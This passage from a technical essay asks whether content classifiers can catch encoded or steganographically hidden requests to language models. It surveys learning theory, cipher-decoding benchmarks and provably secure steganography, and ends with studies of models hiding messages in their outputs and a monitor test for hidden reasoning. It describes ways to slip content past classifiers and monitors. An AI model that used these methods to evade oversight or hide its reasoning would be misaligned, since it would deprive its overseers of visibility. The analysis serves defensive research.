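Recent work on a closely related problem shows how much this freedom can help. In that problem, the attacker may alter each message differently, and a message's perturbation set contains every altered version the attacker could submit. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) studies a method that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote, which doesn't have to match any single classifier in H. The number of examples this method needs grows only in proportion to vc(H), whereas an earlier bound could grow exponentially.

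The reasoning resembles the argument for the Good-Turing estimate. The learner predicts the label of each training example from all the others. If some classifier in H handles every alteration correctly, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to vc(H), however many examples there are, so the error rate shrinks as the sample grows. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) adapts the method to cases where even the best classifier in H makes some mistakes.

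The number of training runs can still be very large. The bagging paper constructs classes of VC dimension d for which a learner needs at least 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 runs of a procedure that fits a classifier to all permitted alterations of its training texts, or about 2.1 million runs for d = 20. With fewer runs, its error in some cases exceeds 20% with probability at least one third, no matter how many examples it has. These classes are specially built, so practical ones may need far fewer runs. But the procedure still requires the developer to know which alterations the attacker can make.

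### Encodings sampled at random

ALICE was given only a random sample of the tables and had to handle the rest. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) analyses this situation in general terms. A "domain" in the paper is a source of labelled examples, such as all messages encoded with one table. The developer gets data from several randomly chosen domains and wants a classifier whose error stays below a threshold in nearly all the others.

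They assume that at least one classifier in H does reasonably well in every domain, and assume nothing else about how the domains are related. The number of domains the developer has to sample depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest group of domains such that, for every way of dividing the group in two, some classifier in H does well on all of one part and badly on all of the other. It is at most proportional to d log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension of H and α is the gap between the error threshold for doing badly and the stricter one for doing well. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of domains.

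This gives an exact way to compare substitution tables with private codebooks. Suppose there are 1,000 codebooks with no phrases in common, and for every selection of codebooks, H contains a classifier that is accurate on those and does no better than chance on the others. However we divide the codebooks, some classifier does well on one part and badly on the other, so the dimension is 1,000. A developer who sampled 500 codebooks would have no information about the other 500. There are far more substitution tables, but a classifier that solves them by letter frequencies and word patterns will do about as well on one as on another.

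ALICE probably failed with 1,000 tables because the network was large enough to memorise them. A network that memorises its sample can do well on every table in it and badly on the rest, so success on the sample doesn't show that it has learned to solve the cipher. A larger sample is harder to memorise, and with 1,500 tables the network learned the general solution.

If codebooks reuse the same phrases with conflicting meanings, the theory doesn't apply. No classifier can then do well on all of them, because "water the ferns" would be harmless in one codebook and disallowed in another.

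Dwork and colleagues measure success domain by domain because an average can mislead. A classifier with an average error of 25% might be perfect in three quarters of domains and always wrong in the rest, and an attacker who finds one of those domains can keep using it. For the same reason, high average accuracy on held-out encodings is weaker evidence than it seems unless the developer also reports accuracy on the worst ones.

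The guarantee also depends on new domains coming from the same distribution as the sampled ones, and it allows a small share of failures. If a classifier fails on one table in a million, about 4 × 10²⁰ substitution tables get past it. Someone who can test random tables against the classifier would need about a million attempts on average to find one. ALICE was tested on random tables, which would rarely include such exceptions, so its near-perfect score doesn't rule them out.

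### Encodings the developer can't specify

Uncertainty about T can make the worst-case rule perform badly. Montasser, Shao and Abbe illustrate this with three classifiers and three transformations. One classifier has 1% error on two transformations and 49% on the third, while another has 49% error on all three. Both have the same worst-case error, so the rule may select the second, even though the first is better.

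One proposal is to choose the classifier that has low training error on the most transformations. With enough examples, if any classifier in the hypothesis class H has a true error of at most ε/3 on k transformations, the chosen classifier has a true error of at most 3ε on at least k. A developer can also give more weight to the encodings that attackers seem most likely to use.

This helps when the developer has a long list of candidate encodings and doesn't know which of them a classifier can learn. It doesn't protect against an encoding missing from the list. It also gives up accuracy on the hardest encodings to do well on the others, which suits accidental changes in the data better than an adversary who looks for the weakest point.

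*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) does without the list, and its learner discovers from attacks what the attacker can do. The number of attacks it needs depends on the Littlestone dimension of H, the most mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner that labels examples one at a time and sees the correct answer after each.

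The Littlestone dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. For the classifiers that flag texts above some cut-off, with about a million (2²⁰) cut-offs to choose from, the VC dimension is still 1 but the Littlestone dimension is 20. A learner that always guesses the middle of the remaining range at least halves the possibilities with each mistake, so it makes at most 20 mistakes, and an opponent can force all 20. The Littlestone dimension grows as cut-offs are added, and it is infinite if the cut-off can be any real number.

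In the most favourable version, the learner has a perfect attack oracle, which takes any classifier and labelled example and either supplies a permitted alteration that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. The learner goes through its training examples repeatedly, corrects the classifier whenever the oracle finds a successful attack, and stops after a full pass without one. If some classifier in H can withstand every permitted alteration, the learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the Littlestone dimension divided by the target error.

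Ordinary data can't replace the oracle. For the cut-off classifiers, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the Littlestone dimension, even if the learner knows exactly how ordinary texts are distributed. A developer with unlimited harmless and disallowed messages in plain English would still need to find out how attackers can alter those messages.

Real attack tools often miss weaknesses, so Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro also consider an imperfect attacker. The learner can still achieve low error, but only against future attacks from the same attacker, and only if that attacker doesn't adapt. A red team hired to test a classifier fits this model if real attackers behave as the red team did.

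They also consider an attacker who knows the current classifier and adapts to it. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered text with its correct label and updates. The number of successful attacks is then at most the Littlestone dimension. With a million cut-offs, that is 20, and some attacker can succeed at least about ten times against any learner. These limits apply to classifiers that must label every text, and they differ for classifiers that may abstain.

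If these conditions held for a content classifier, attackers would get through a limited number of times, after which nothing new would work. The conditions require that some classifier in H can withstand everything the attacker can do, but two people with a new private codebook can prevent any classifier in H from doing so. They also require that every successful attack is discovered, but a platform learns only of the attacks that somebody notices.

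## The receiver must be able to decode

An encoding helps an attacker only if the receiver can undo it. The receiver must know the key and be able to decode the message in the time available, so an encoding that is reversible in principle can still be useless.

These requirements rule out most mathematically possible encodings. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ strings of ten letters, and a randomly chosen encoding of them would be a table with that many entries and no pattern to shorten it. No sender could pass on such a table. A usable encoding needs a rule short enough to share and simple enough for the receiver to follow, so the range of usable encodings depends on who or what is decoding.

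### People, processors and language models

A person can read "m33t at n00n" without instructions because people fill in gaps from context. But people are slow at exact work. Someone decoding a 600-letter message by hand with a substitution table would need 20 minutes at two seconds a letter. Spammers who write to strangers therefore have to use disguises that people can read at a glance.

A processor needs complete instructions, so someone who sends an encrypted program usually has to supply the decryption routine and the key, often inside the program, where an analyst can find them. *CREBench* (2026) compares human experts with language-model agents on programs that contain ciphers. The experts could sometimes recover the hidden answer without fully identifying the cipher, by extracting the keystream, which is the sequence of values that the cipher combines with the message. Some agents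 kept trying to identify the algorithm when they already had enough information to decrypt.

A language model can follow a written rule and guess at damaged words, but its mistakes accumulate. If it decodes each letter correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get a 10-letter message entirely right about 90% of the time and a 300-letter message about 5% of the time. A message with a few wrong letters is often still readable, so tests that demand a perfect answer can understate how useful an encoding is.

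### How well language models decode

In 2025, language models could decode only a few kinds of encoded text. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, encoded 501 English texts with each of nine methods and asked seven models to recover the originals without the method or key. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exactly recovered 98% of texts encoded with a three-letter shift, 96% in Morse code and 92% in a reversed alphabet. For each of the other six methods, it recovered 1% or less. Maskey and colleagues concluded that models decrypt only texts encoded with methods that occur in their training text.

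Some of those failures have other explanations. One of the six methods was AES, a modern cipher designed to be unreadable without the key. Another was Bacon's cipher, which has no key but replaces each letter with five letters. A follow-up paper, *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025), points out that Bacon's cipher is rare in training text and makes the input almost eight times as long in tokens.

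*CipherBank* (2025) found that models were better at decrypting familiar writing, such as quotations from Shakespeare, than the kind of private data that people really encrypt. This suggests that they were partly guessing plausible text instead of applying the decryption rule. The best of the 18 models in that benchmark solved 45% of its 2,358 problems, according to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026).

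By August 2026, several models could follow such rules almost perfectly. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave models an encoded word and the rule for decoding it, with no tools. Some rules reversed the alphabet, which turns "meet at noon" into "nvvg zg mllm". Harder rules multiplied each letter's number before shifting it, or changed the shift with the letter's position. The word could also be deliberately misspelled, to catch models that guess the nearest real word. GPT-5.5 scored 100%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 99% and Claude Opus 5 85%. Claude Fable 5 scored only 15%, but the benchmark counts a correct answer as wrong if it comes with any extra text, and Anthropic's models often added their reasoning.

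The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because Maskey and colleagues used whole texts and withheld the rule. Still, a model that can apply a rule given in the prompt isn't limited to ciphers it saw in training.

Models are much worse at identifying an encryption method when they have only the encrypted data. In *ACTS*, Ibrahim and Salama (2026) gave three openly available models 127 encrypted files and asked which of seven encryption methods had produced each one. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The models averaged 30.8% from the encrypted data alone and 71.7% when they could also see file names that contained the answer. An agent with analysis tools got 41.3% without the file names. The test measured whether models could name the method, not whether they could read the message, and it left out the leading closed models because of their cost. Good encryption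 also leaves few clues, and in their larger tests the most useful ones were structural, such as file size.

### Keys that anyone can find

The key to Morse code is a public table, so a classifier that recognises Morse has everything it needs to decode it. With less familiar methods, a classifier may have access to the key but fail to find it.

In 1653, the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart ended a book with a puzzle of 64 numbers that went unsolved for more than 350 years. Claude Fable 5.1 found that the key was the book itself (Jaff 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*). The puzzle has two lines of 32 numbers and follows 32 passages of text. In each line, the first number gives the position of a word in the first passage, the second number a word in the second passage, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a prayer for King Charles II.

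Earlier solvers had tried counting how often each number occurred, which couldn't work because the number 5 stands for O, N and S in the first line alone. The model needed 44 minutes and 176,000 tokens to work out where to look. Once a solver knows that, decoding takes only a few dozen lookups.

Two people could also agree privately on which book to use. If they chose from a million books, the choice would contain about 20 bits of uncertainty, compared with 88 for a substitution table. By the unicity formula, six or seven letters would in theory be enough to identify the book, though real messages would need somewhat more. An operator with digital copies of the books could test them all if it suspected a book cipher.

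### Keys in the conversation

If a user invents a code and explains it to the model in the same conversation, a classifier that reads the whole conversation also has the key, but it may not be able to use it.

A small model can learn to decode simple codes. Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (*Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, 2025) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters, about 1/800 the size of an 8-billion-parameter guard model, on prompts that alternated encoded letters with their originals. Each of more than 250,000 prompts used a new random substitution table, so the network couldn't rely on memorised tables. It learned to work out the table from the pairs in the prompt, and did slightly better than a program that looked up known letters and guessed the rest by frequency. It also worked on random letters, though it needed more examples, so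 it wasn't relying only on the patterns of English.

Whole languages are much harder to pick up from a prompt. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim et al., 2026) disguised ten languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, by swapping their letters. GPT-5.1 then translated between them and English with the help of dictionary entries, three translated examples and notes on grammar. This material improved its translations into English, but only 11.9% of them got more than the lowest possible score, which a single critical error is enough to cause. For translations out of English, the figure was 1%.

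This difference matters for a user who wants both sides of a conversation in code. A model that roughly understands an encoded request may be unable to write a usable reply in the same code. The user would then have to choose a simpler code or accept an uncoded answer that an output classifier can read.

Later models do learn a little from such prompts. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tested models on the features of 127 disguised languages. Gemma 4 could name 64% of the languages before they were disguised and none afterwards. Raising the number of translated sentence pairs from 16 to 128 improved its accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Mismatching the pairs lowered its accuracy by 5.3 points with 128 pairs, so it was using the connection between each sentence and its translation.

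Models show a similar limit with programming languages. In *EsoLang-Bench*, models that solved 85–95% of standard coding problems solved at most 11% in obscure programming languages. Adding worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference, but feedback from running the programs helped.

Explaining an invented language therefore isn't enough to make it usable. A code that replaces a few phrases, such as "water the ferns" for "meet", is easy for a capable model to apply, but a language with its own vocabulary and grammar may not be. This helps the classifier because users can only get results from codes the model can learn from an explanation, and the classifier can read the same explanation.

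### Keys shared in secret

If two people agree on a key in person, a classifier that sees their entire online conversation may still lack the key. It then has to break the cipher, and whether it can depends on how strong the cipher is and how much text it has.

Old ciphers no longer offer much protection. In 1809, Napoleon's stepson Eugène sent one of the emperor's generals a coded letter that nobody since had been able to read. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that an engineer, Carter Church, gave GPT-6 Astra one image and one prompt, and the model solved the cipher in six hours. Church trusts the result because a wrong key would almost certainly not produce coherent text that also fits the history. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved historical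 ciphers, found that people using AI had solved most of them since mid-September 2026. Some of the rest have too little data to work with.

As of July 2026, nobody had a practical attack on the full version of AES, a modern cipher that scrambles data in at least ten rounds. The best known attack on a seven-round version takes about 2⁹⁹ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 20,000 years. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on 49 encryption schemes and related designs with known practical weaknesses. The models broke between 65% and 86% of them and found some apparently new attacks. But they had the source code of each scheme and could often query a system that held the key, while a classifier may have only one intercepted message.

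A classifier might at least detect that a message is encrypted, since strongly encrypted text looks random, but the sender and receiver can also use a shared key to hide the message in ordinary text.

Secret keys are less useful when the receiver is a language model. The model normally starts a conversation with only what it learned in training and the text it receives as input (its context). A secret key therefore has to go into the context, where the classifier can see it too.

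### The parity argument

This leads to an argument that a language model can't understand an encoded request that an equally capable classifier would be unable to read:

1. To carry out an encoded request, the model has to recover its content.
2. It can do this using only its training, its context and a limited amount of computing.
3. The classifier has the same context, at least as much relevant knowledge and skill, and at least as much computing.
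4. Therefore, the classifier can recover the content too.

The conclusion follows if all the premises hold. An operator could come close to satisfying the third by using a second copy of the model as the classifier, because the second copy can learn any code that the first can learn from the conversation.

The first premise needs care because a model might respond correctly without fully decoding its input. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) tested this by replacing words in ordinary tasks using either a reversible or an irreversible substitution. Six models did better with the reversible version on all four datasets, which suggests they were partly decoding it, but the gap was small. But if a model can act on a rough idea of the content, an equally capable classifier can form the same idea.

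The conclusion is also only that the classifier *can* decode the request, which doesn't mean it will. The user tells the model to decode, while the classifier has to realise by itself that it needs to. Maskey, Dras and Naseem describe a similar gap in models' own safety training, which may not cover some kinds of input that the models can understand. A developer has to train the classifier to follow definitions and instructions in the conversation before judging it.

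When the model replies, the receiver is the user, who may have a key that never appears in the conversation. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. If a model encrypted its answer this way, neither it nor the classifier could decrypt the result. The classifier would have to judge the request, or see the answer before the model encrypted it.

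### Unequal budgets

Operators rarely give a classifier as much computing as the model it protects, since the classifier has to check every request and users expect quick answers. Suppose a classifier normally uses 500 tokens per request. Urquhart's puzzle took 176,000 tokens, 352 times as many. An operator could use that many on one request in a thousand, which would add an average of 176 tokens per request, or about 35%. But a shorter check would first have to identify which requests need the longer one.

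When the key is in the conversation, decoding takes far less work, so the main problem is whether a small classifier can do it. In tests by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 11% on ciphers that GPT-5.5 decoded perfectly. A classifier only as capable as GPT-5.4 Mini would miss many codes that GPT-5.5 can read.

Training can close part of this gap. The networks built by Shen and Smith and by Korrapati and colleagues are tiny by current standards, and both learned to handle substitution tables they had never seen. But each handles only the kinds of cipher it was trained for, while a large model can follow a rule its user has just made up. Cryptographers can also design puzzles that take a set amount of computing to solve, which turns a difference in computing power between the filter and the model into a formal gap in what they can decode.

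### Split messages, code and training

An attacker might define a code in one conversation and use it in another, so that a classifier checking each conversation separately never sees both parts. This doesn't work on a model without memory, which also lacks the definition in the second conversation. If the service stores notes about the user and adds them to later conversations, the model gets the definition back, but the operator can show the classifier the same notes so that it has the same information as the model.

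Detection is harder when a person puts the pieces together. Someone could ask harmless-looking questions in separate conversations and combine the answers, so that no single context would contain the whole message. To detect this, a classifier would need the user's history across conversations, and possibly across accounts.

Many models can also write and run code, which lets them decode messages they would get wrong by reasoning in words. On 40 algorithmic tasks in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, running code beat reasoning in words by 31.6 percentage points. A classifier that can't run code is therefore less capable of decoding than the model, even if both are copies of the same network. If the program returns the decoded text to the model, the classifier can read it there, but if the program acts on the text without showing it to the model, the processor is the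 receiver, and the classifier has to inspect or run the program.

Training can break parity more completely. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a private codebook stores the codebook in the model's weights. It then appears in no conversation, and a separately trained classifier with the same context won't have it. This matters most for companies that let customers fine-tune the models they host, or whose training data outsiders can influence. People who run an openly available model on their own computers can just remove the classifier. A hosting company can build the classifier from the fine-tuned model so that both have the codebook, but it would still have to get the classifier to reveal or use it.

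### A limit that moves

A language model can decode only some encodings, which limits what an attacker can send it. This limit shifts as models improve. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that models with stronger reasoning can decode more of the complex ciphers that users invent.

An attacker benefits only from encodings that the model can decode and the classifier can't. Suppose a model can decode 100 families of encodings and its classifier can decode 90 of them, leaving 10 for an attacker to use. The developer then releases a model that can decode 200. If it keeps the old classifier, the number of unprotected families rises from 10 to 110. If it builds a new classifier that can decode 190 of the 200, the number stays at 10. Progress in models therefore opens new gaps mainly when classifiers fall behind.

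Better models also make some encodings less useful to attackers. The cipher that protected Eugène's letter for two centuries is now a poor choice for anyone whose messages a capable model might examine, although a platform that needs six hours to read one message can't check everyone's mail this way. Two people with a strong cipher and a secret key don't have to wait for better models. Their computers can already decode messages that no classifier can read, so the platform can only try to detect that they are using such a cipher.

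## Messages hidden in ordinary text

A platform that can't read an encoded message can still notice it, since a string like "kuub rb sccs" is not English. Steganography removes this clue by hiding the message in text that looks like ordinary messages. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) mention a British police force that had the same problem with encrypted radio, because criminals reacted to the mere presence of encrypted signals nearby.

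### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture of steganography comes from Gustavus Simmons, who presented it in 1983 and published it the next year. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will deliver only those that look innocent, so they have to hide their plan in such letters. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the story stood in for a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report how many missiles were there, without also secretly transmitting the missiles' locations.

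A passive warden reads the letters and raises the alarm if one looks suspicious, while an active warden also changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of a censor who changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", prompting the reply "is father dead or deceased?" A content classifier resembles a passive warden because it labels text without rewriting it.

### A limit on every classifier

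Detecting hidden messages is a statistical test in the model that Cachin (2000) sets out in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, first presented in 1998. Let P_C be the distribution of ordinary text, which gives the probability of each text the sender might innocently send. Let P_S be the distribution of texts that carry hidden messages. The relative entropy between them is

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(c) log₂(P_C(c) / P_S(c)),

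where the sum runs over all texts c. It measures in bits how far the two distributions differ, and it is zero only if they are identical. Cachin calls a system ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if ε is zero.

A limit on every possible classifier follows in three steps:

1. A classifier turns each text into one of two labels, "hidden message" or "ordinary". It therefore reduces P_C and P_S to two numbers, the share of each kind of text that it flags.
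2. Processing can't increase relative entropy, because giving different texts the same label only discards differences between them. The relative entropy between the two sets of labels is therefore also at most ε.
3. Let α be the share of ordinary texts that the classifier wrongly flags, and β the share of hidden messages that it misses. Then

α log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ ε.

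If a classifier never flags ordinary text, α is zero and the inequality becomes β ≥ 2^−ε. When ε is 0.1, the classifier must miss at least 93% of hidden messages. Allowing a false positive rate of 0.1% raises the maximum share it can catch only from 6.7% to about 7.2%.

These steps apply to any classifier, whatever its size, design or training. When ε is zero, the classifier must flag the same share of ordinary texts as of texts with hidden messages, so it does no better than guessing. More training data can't change this, because the examples labelled "hidden message" come from the same distribution as those labelled "ordinary".

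A small positive ε gives much weaker protection, because evidence accumulates across texts. If a sender sends 100 independent texts, each with a relative entropy of 0.1 bits, the total is 10 bits and the minimum miss rate falls from 93% to about 0.1%. Cachin notes that the best statistical test does improve exponentially with the number of texts. An operator who examines an account's whole history may therefore detect what they would miss in any single message.

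### Two bits in four sentences

Suppose someone sends a friend one of four remarks every morning, each with probability 1/4. We can number them in binary: "The ferns look dry" (00), "The kettle is on" (01), "It rained all night" (10) and "The cat is asleep" (11). The choice of remark can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits, enough to pick one of four hidden messages: "no meeting" (00), "meet at nine" (01), "meet at noon" (10) or "meet at five" (11).

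If the friends used these numbers directly, and "meet at noon" made up 70% of their hidden messages and the others 10% each, "It rained all night" would appear on 70% of mornings instead of 25%. The relative entropy would be about 0.62 bits per remark, and a warden who kept count would soon become suspicious.

Suppose the friends also share two secret random bits for each day. The sender flips a bit of the message wherever that day's key has a 1. With the key 11, "meet at noon" changes from 10 to 01, so the sender writes "The kettle is on", and the receiver flips the bits back. All four keys are equally likely, so every hidden message produces each remark with probability 1/4. P_S therefore equals P_C, and the relative entropy is zero. Even a warden who knows the method, the numbering and the four meanings can't tell a morning with a hidden message from one without.

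The friends need a new key each day. If they kept the same one, "meet at noon" would always produce the same remark, and the 70% pattern would return.

The proof also depends on an accurate description of ordinary text. "It rained all night" would be a poor choice after a dry night, so Cachin's model lets the distribution of ordinary messages depend on outside events such as the weather. By the same definition, a string encrypted with a one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length, is perfectly hidden if people on that channel normally send random strings. But in a prison, as Cachin remarks, "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption".

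### Wardens with limited computing power

Cachin's bound holds even against a warden with unlimited computing power. Real classifiers have limits, and Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, give a definition that takes them into account. Their warden can collect samples of ordinary text and choose which messages the sender hides. It then receives texts that either carry those messages or are ordinary, and has to say which. Its advantage is

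|Pr[says "hidden" when messages are present] − Pr[says "hidden" when the text is ordinary]|.

A system is secure if no warden within a given limit on time and queries has an advantage above ε. The warden can use its computing time to train a classifier, so the definition covers trained classifiers too.

The proof of security is by contradiction, because anyone with a successful detector could use it to break the underlying cryptography. Hopper and colleagues show that secure steganography of this kind exists if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on these functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

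In this version, the sender needs only a way to draw samples of ordinary text, not a formula for it. The text must also be unpredictable enough that every possible next passage has a probability below one half. Hopper and colleagues call the source of samples the weakest point of their constructions. A person serving as the source, for example, may be unable to write independent versions of the same letter. The 2009 journal version proves that one-way functions and the ability to sample ordinary text are both necessary.

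The two parties don't even need to share a secret beforehand. In *Public-Key Steganography* (2004), von Ahn and Hopper describe provably secure methods for people who have never met, though a warden with unlimited computing power could defeat them.

### Perfect security with a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a sender who uses one knows the exact distribution of the model's text. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022), Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues worked out what perfect security requires in this setting.

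Encryption first makes the message look like random bits. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities for those bits and the text, in which each keeps its own distribution. Suppose the sender has one random bit to hide and normally sends remark A half the time and remarks B and C a quarter of the time each. One coupling pairs 0 with A, and 1 with either B or C with equal probability. The remarks keep their usual frequencies, and the receiver learns the bit every time. Another coupling, in which the remark is independent of the bit, is just as undetectable but carries no information.

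Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it corresponds to a coupling, and that such a method carries the most information when the entropy of the joint table is lowest. In the example, this entropy is 1.5 bits for the coupling that reveals the bit and 2.5 bits for the one that doesn't.

They tested the approach with GPT-2, an early language model. The measured difference between ordinary and message-carrying text was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while the differences for three earlier methods were many orders of magnitude larger. The most efficient setting took about ten times as long as running the model alone. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) adds that the method makes some errors and is hard to use with a model's full vocabulary.

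"Perfect" here means indistinguishable from GPT-2's own writing. Someone who had always written their own letters would attract attention if they suddenly sounded like GPT-2. The assumption that such text looks ordinary is more realistic where people already post a lot of text written by language models and the sender can run one of those models.

### What one undetectable method proves

With provable steganography, text that looks normal can carry a message that a receiver with the key can decode but the classifier can't. This is a counterexample to the strongest form of the coverage claim.

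Hiding messages this way also defeats coverage without requiring new methods. Two people can use one published method for years and change only the key. The developer can study the method and train on unlimited examples of it, and the classifier will still do no better than chance. This is open-ended only in the sense of unlearnability, one of the term's four meanings.

Not every attacker can meet these conditions. Two people with their own computers can exchange keys, run the same language model and decode each other's texts. A spammer can't, because the strangers who receive the spam have no key and no reason to look for a hidden message. Someone who wants a hosted language model to act on a hidden request usually can't either, because the key has to go into the conversation, where the operator can read it. Hiding the model's reply would also require control of the software that chooses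 the model's words, which the operator holds. The coverage claim can therefore fail for private correspondence and still hold for spam and for many requests to language models.

### How much a text can carry

The number of bits a perfectly secure method can hide is at most the entropy of the ordinary text, which is two bits per remark in the four-sentence example. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes methods that approach this limit when each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. At 1.5 bits of entropy per letter, 64 letters of English could in theory hide the 96 bits that a computer normally uses to store "meet at noon".

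The limit is much lower for a sender who knows the distribution of ordinary text only approximately. Suppose that hiding p bits in each message slightly distorts the distribution. The relative entropy typically grows with the square of a small distortion, so we can write it as kp² per message, where k is a constant. Over n messages the total is nkp², and keeping this below ε requires

p ≤ √(ε / kn).

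The total number of hidden bits, np, is then at most √(εn/k). This limit grows with the square root of the number of messages, which *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) calls the square root law of imperfect steganography. If 100 messages can safely hide 50 bits, 10,000 messages can hide only 500. Hiding 15,000 bits, about enough for a document of 10,000 letters, would take nine million messages.

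The square root law doesn't hold in every model of steganography. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points to models in which the amount of information that can be hidden grows in direct proportion to the text sent, and attributes the difference to disagreement over which methods are realistic. Even where the law holds, a short signal such as the time of a meeting is still easy to hide.

### Wardens who rewrite

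Hopper and colleagues point out that an active warden with no restrictions can destroy any hidden message by replacing each text with a fresh ordinary one. In the four-sentence example, the warden would send a random remark instead, and the receiver would learn nothing. This would also make the service useless for honest correspondence, so Hopper and colleagues consider wardens who can change texts only within limits. They prove that hidden messages can survive if those changes rarely make one ordinary text pass for another.

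Paraphrasing is a natural choice for such a warden, and a filter that rewrites prompts works similarly. A message can survive paraphrasing if it is hidden in the meaning of the text. If "The kettle is on" becomes "I've just put the kettle on", the friend can still tell which of the four remarks it was. Methods that depend on exact wording are more fragile. According to *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026), even a minor edit can spoil recovery when both sides use the same language model and prompt to hide and extract the message.

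*Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025) presents more robust schemes, whose messages remain recoverable after deliberate paraphrasing. Anderson and Petitcolas suggest an extreme case, in which a short story encodes the message in the places it mentions and their order. A censor would have to rework the plot to remove the message. More generally, paraphrasing that preserves all of a text's meaning can't remove a message encoded in that meaning.

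### What current models can do

Researchers have recently tested whether language models can hide and recover messages by following instructions, without special software. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash hide short messages in 7,200 answers to ordinary requests. The models then tried to recover the messages from their own answers.

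In 706 of the answers, the message could be recovered from patterns that the instructions hadn't specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these. Under one set of instructions, Gemini recovered 331 of its 400 messages even though the team's original checking program found no encodings of the expected form. The team had to study the answers and write new checks. This is a small example of an inspector missing encodings that weren't on its list. The new checks also used the original messages, which a warden wouldn't have.

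The models differed greatly in how well they recovered the hidden messages. From the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157, GPT-5.4 Mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. Much of Claude's difficulty was in knowing where to look. On another set of 72 texts, it recovered 5 messages without an explanation of how to extract the hidden symbols and 57 with one. Gemini may have succeeded partly by guessing. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character in each of 58 hidden messages, Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the altered one only 4 times.

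Longer messages are also harder for models to hide. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether 28 models could hide sequences of digits in answers to unrelated questions. Claude Opus 4.5, the best at short sequences, got 92% of the digits right when hiding four, 78% with eight and 29% with sixteen. It hid the whole sequence correctly in 54% of trials with four digits and in none with sixteen. In 83 further trials, five models tried to work through a mathematics problem in hidden form while answering another question, and none succeeded. Within the Claude Opus family, average accuracy on the digit task rose from 43% to 55% over three versions, so these results may understate what newer models can do.

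These weaknesses don't protect a platform against two people who use dedicated software. Such software needs a language model only for its word probabilities, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues got good enough ones from GPT-2, which is far weaker than any model in these tests.

### Watching what the receiver does

Cachin's bound covers wardens who see only the text. A warden who also sees what the receiver does next has more evidence, and *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this. The test is meant for the reasoning that language models write out before answering, which is difficult to compare with ordinary text because nobody has a collection of samples known to be free of hidden content.

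Their test gives the same text to the suspected receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Let I_rec be the improvement in the receiver's score on some task when it sees the text, and I_sen the improvement in the sentinel's. The normalised steganographic gap is

1 − I_sen / I_rec.

A gap near zero means the text helps both about equally, while a gap near one means it contains something only the receiver can use.

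In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to keep track of coin flips using code words for heads and tails. The gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had none of the code words and 0.29 when it had some of them. With a simpler code, giving the sentinel more tokens for reasoning also narrowed the gap, because it worked out the code more often. The team then trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly closed the gap by making the hidden content readable to the sentinel. A paraphraser that wasn't trained to reduce the gap largely failed to do this.

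In principle the test can detect even perfectly secure steganography, but only if the warden can replay the text, observe the response safely and see its effects soon afterwards. An operator can do this when the receiver is a language model, but can't rerun a conversation between two people to check whether a remark about a kettle made one of them turn up at noon.

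## What the impossibility theorems prove

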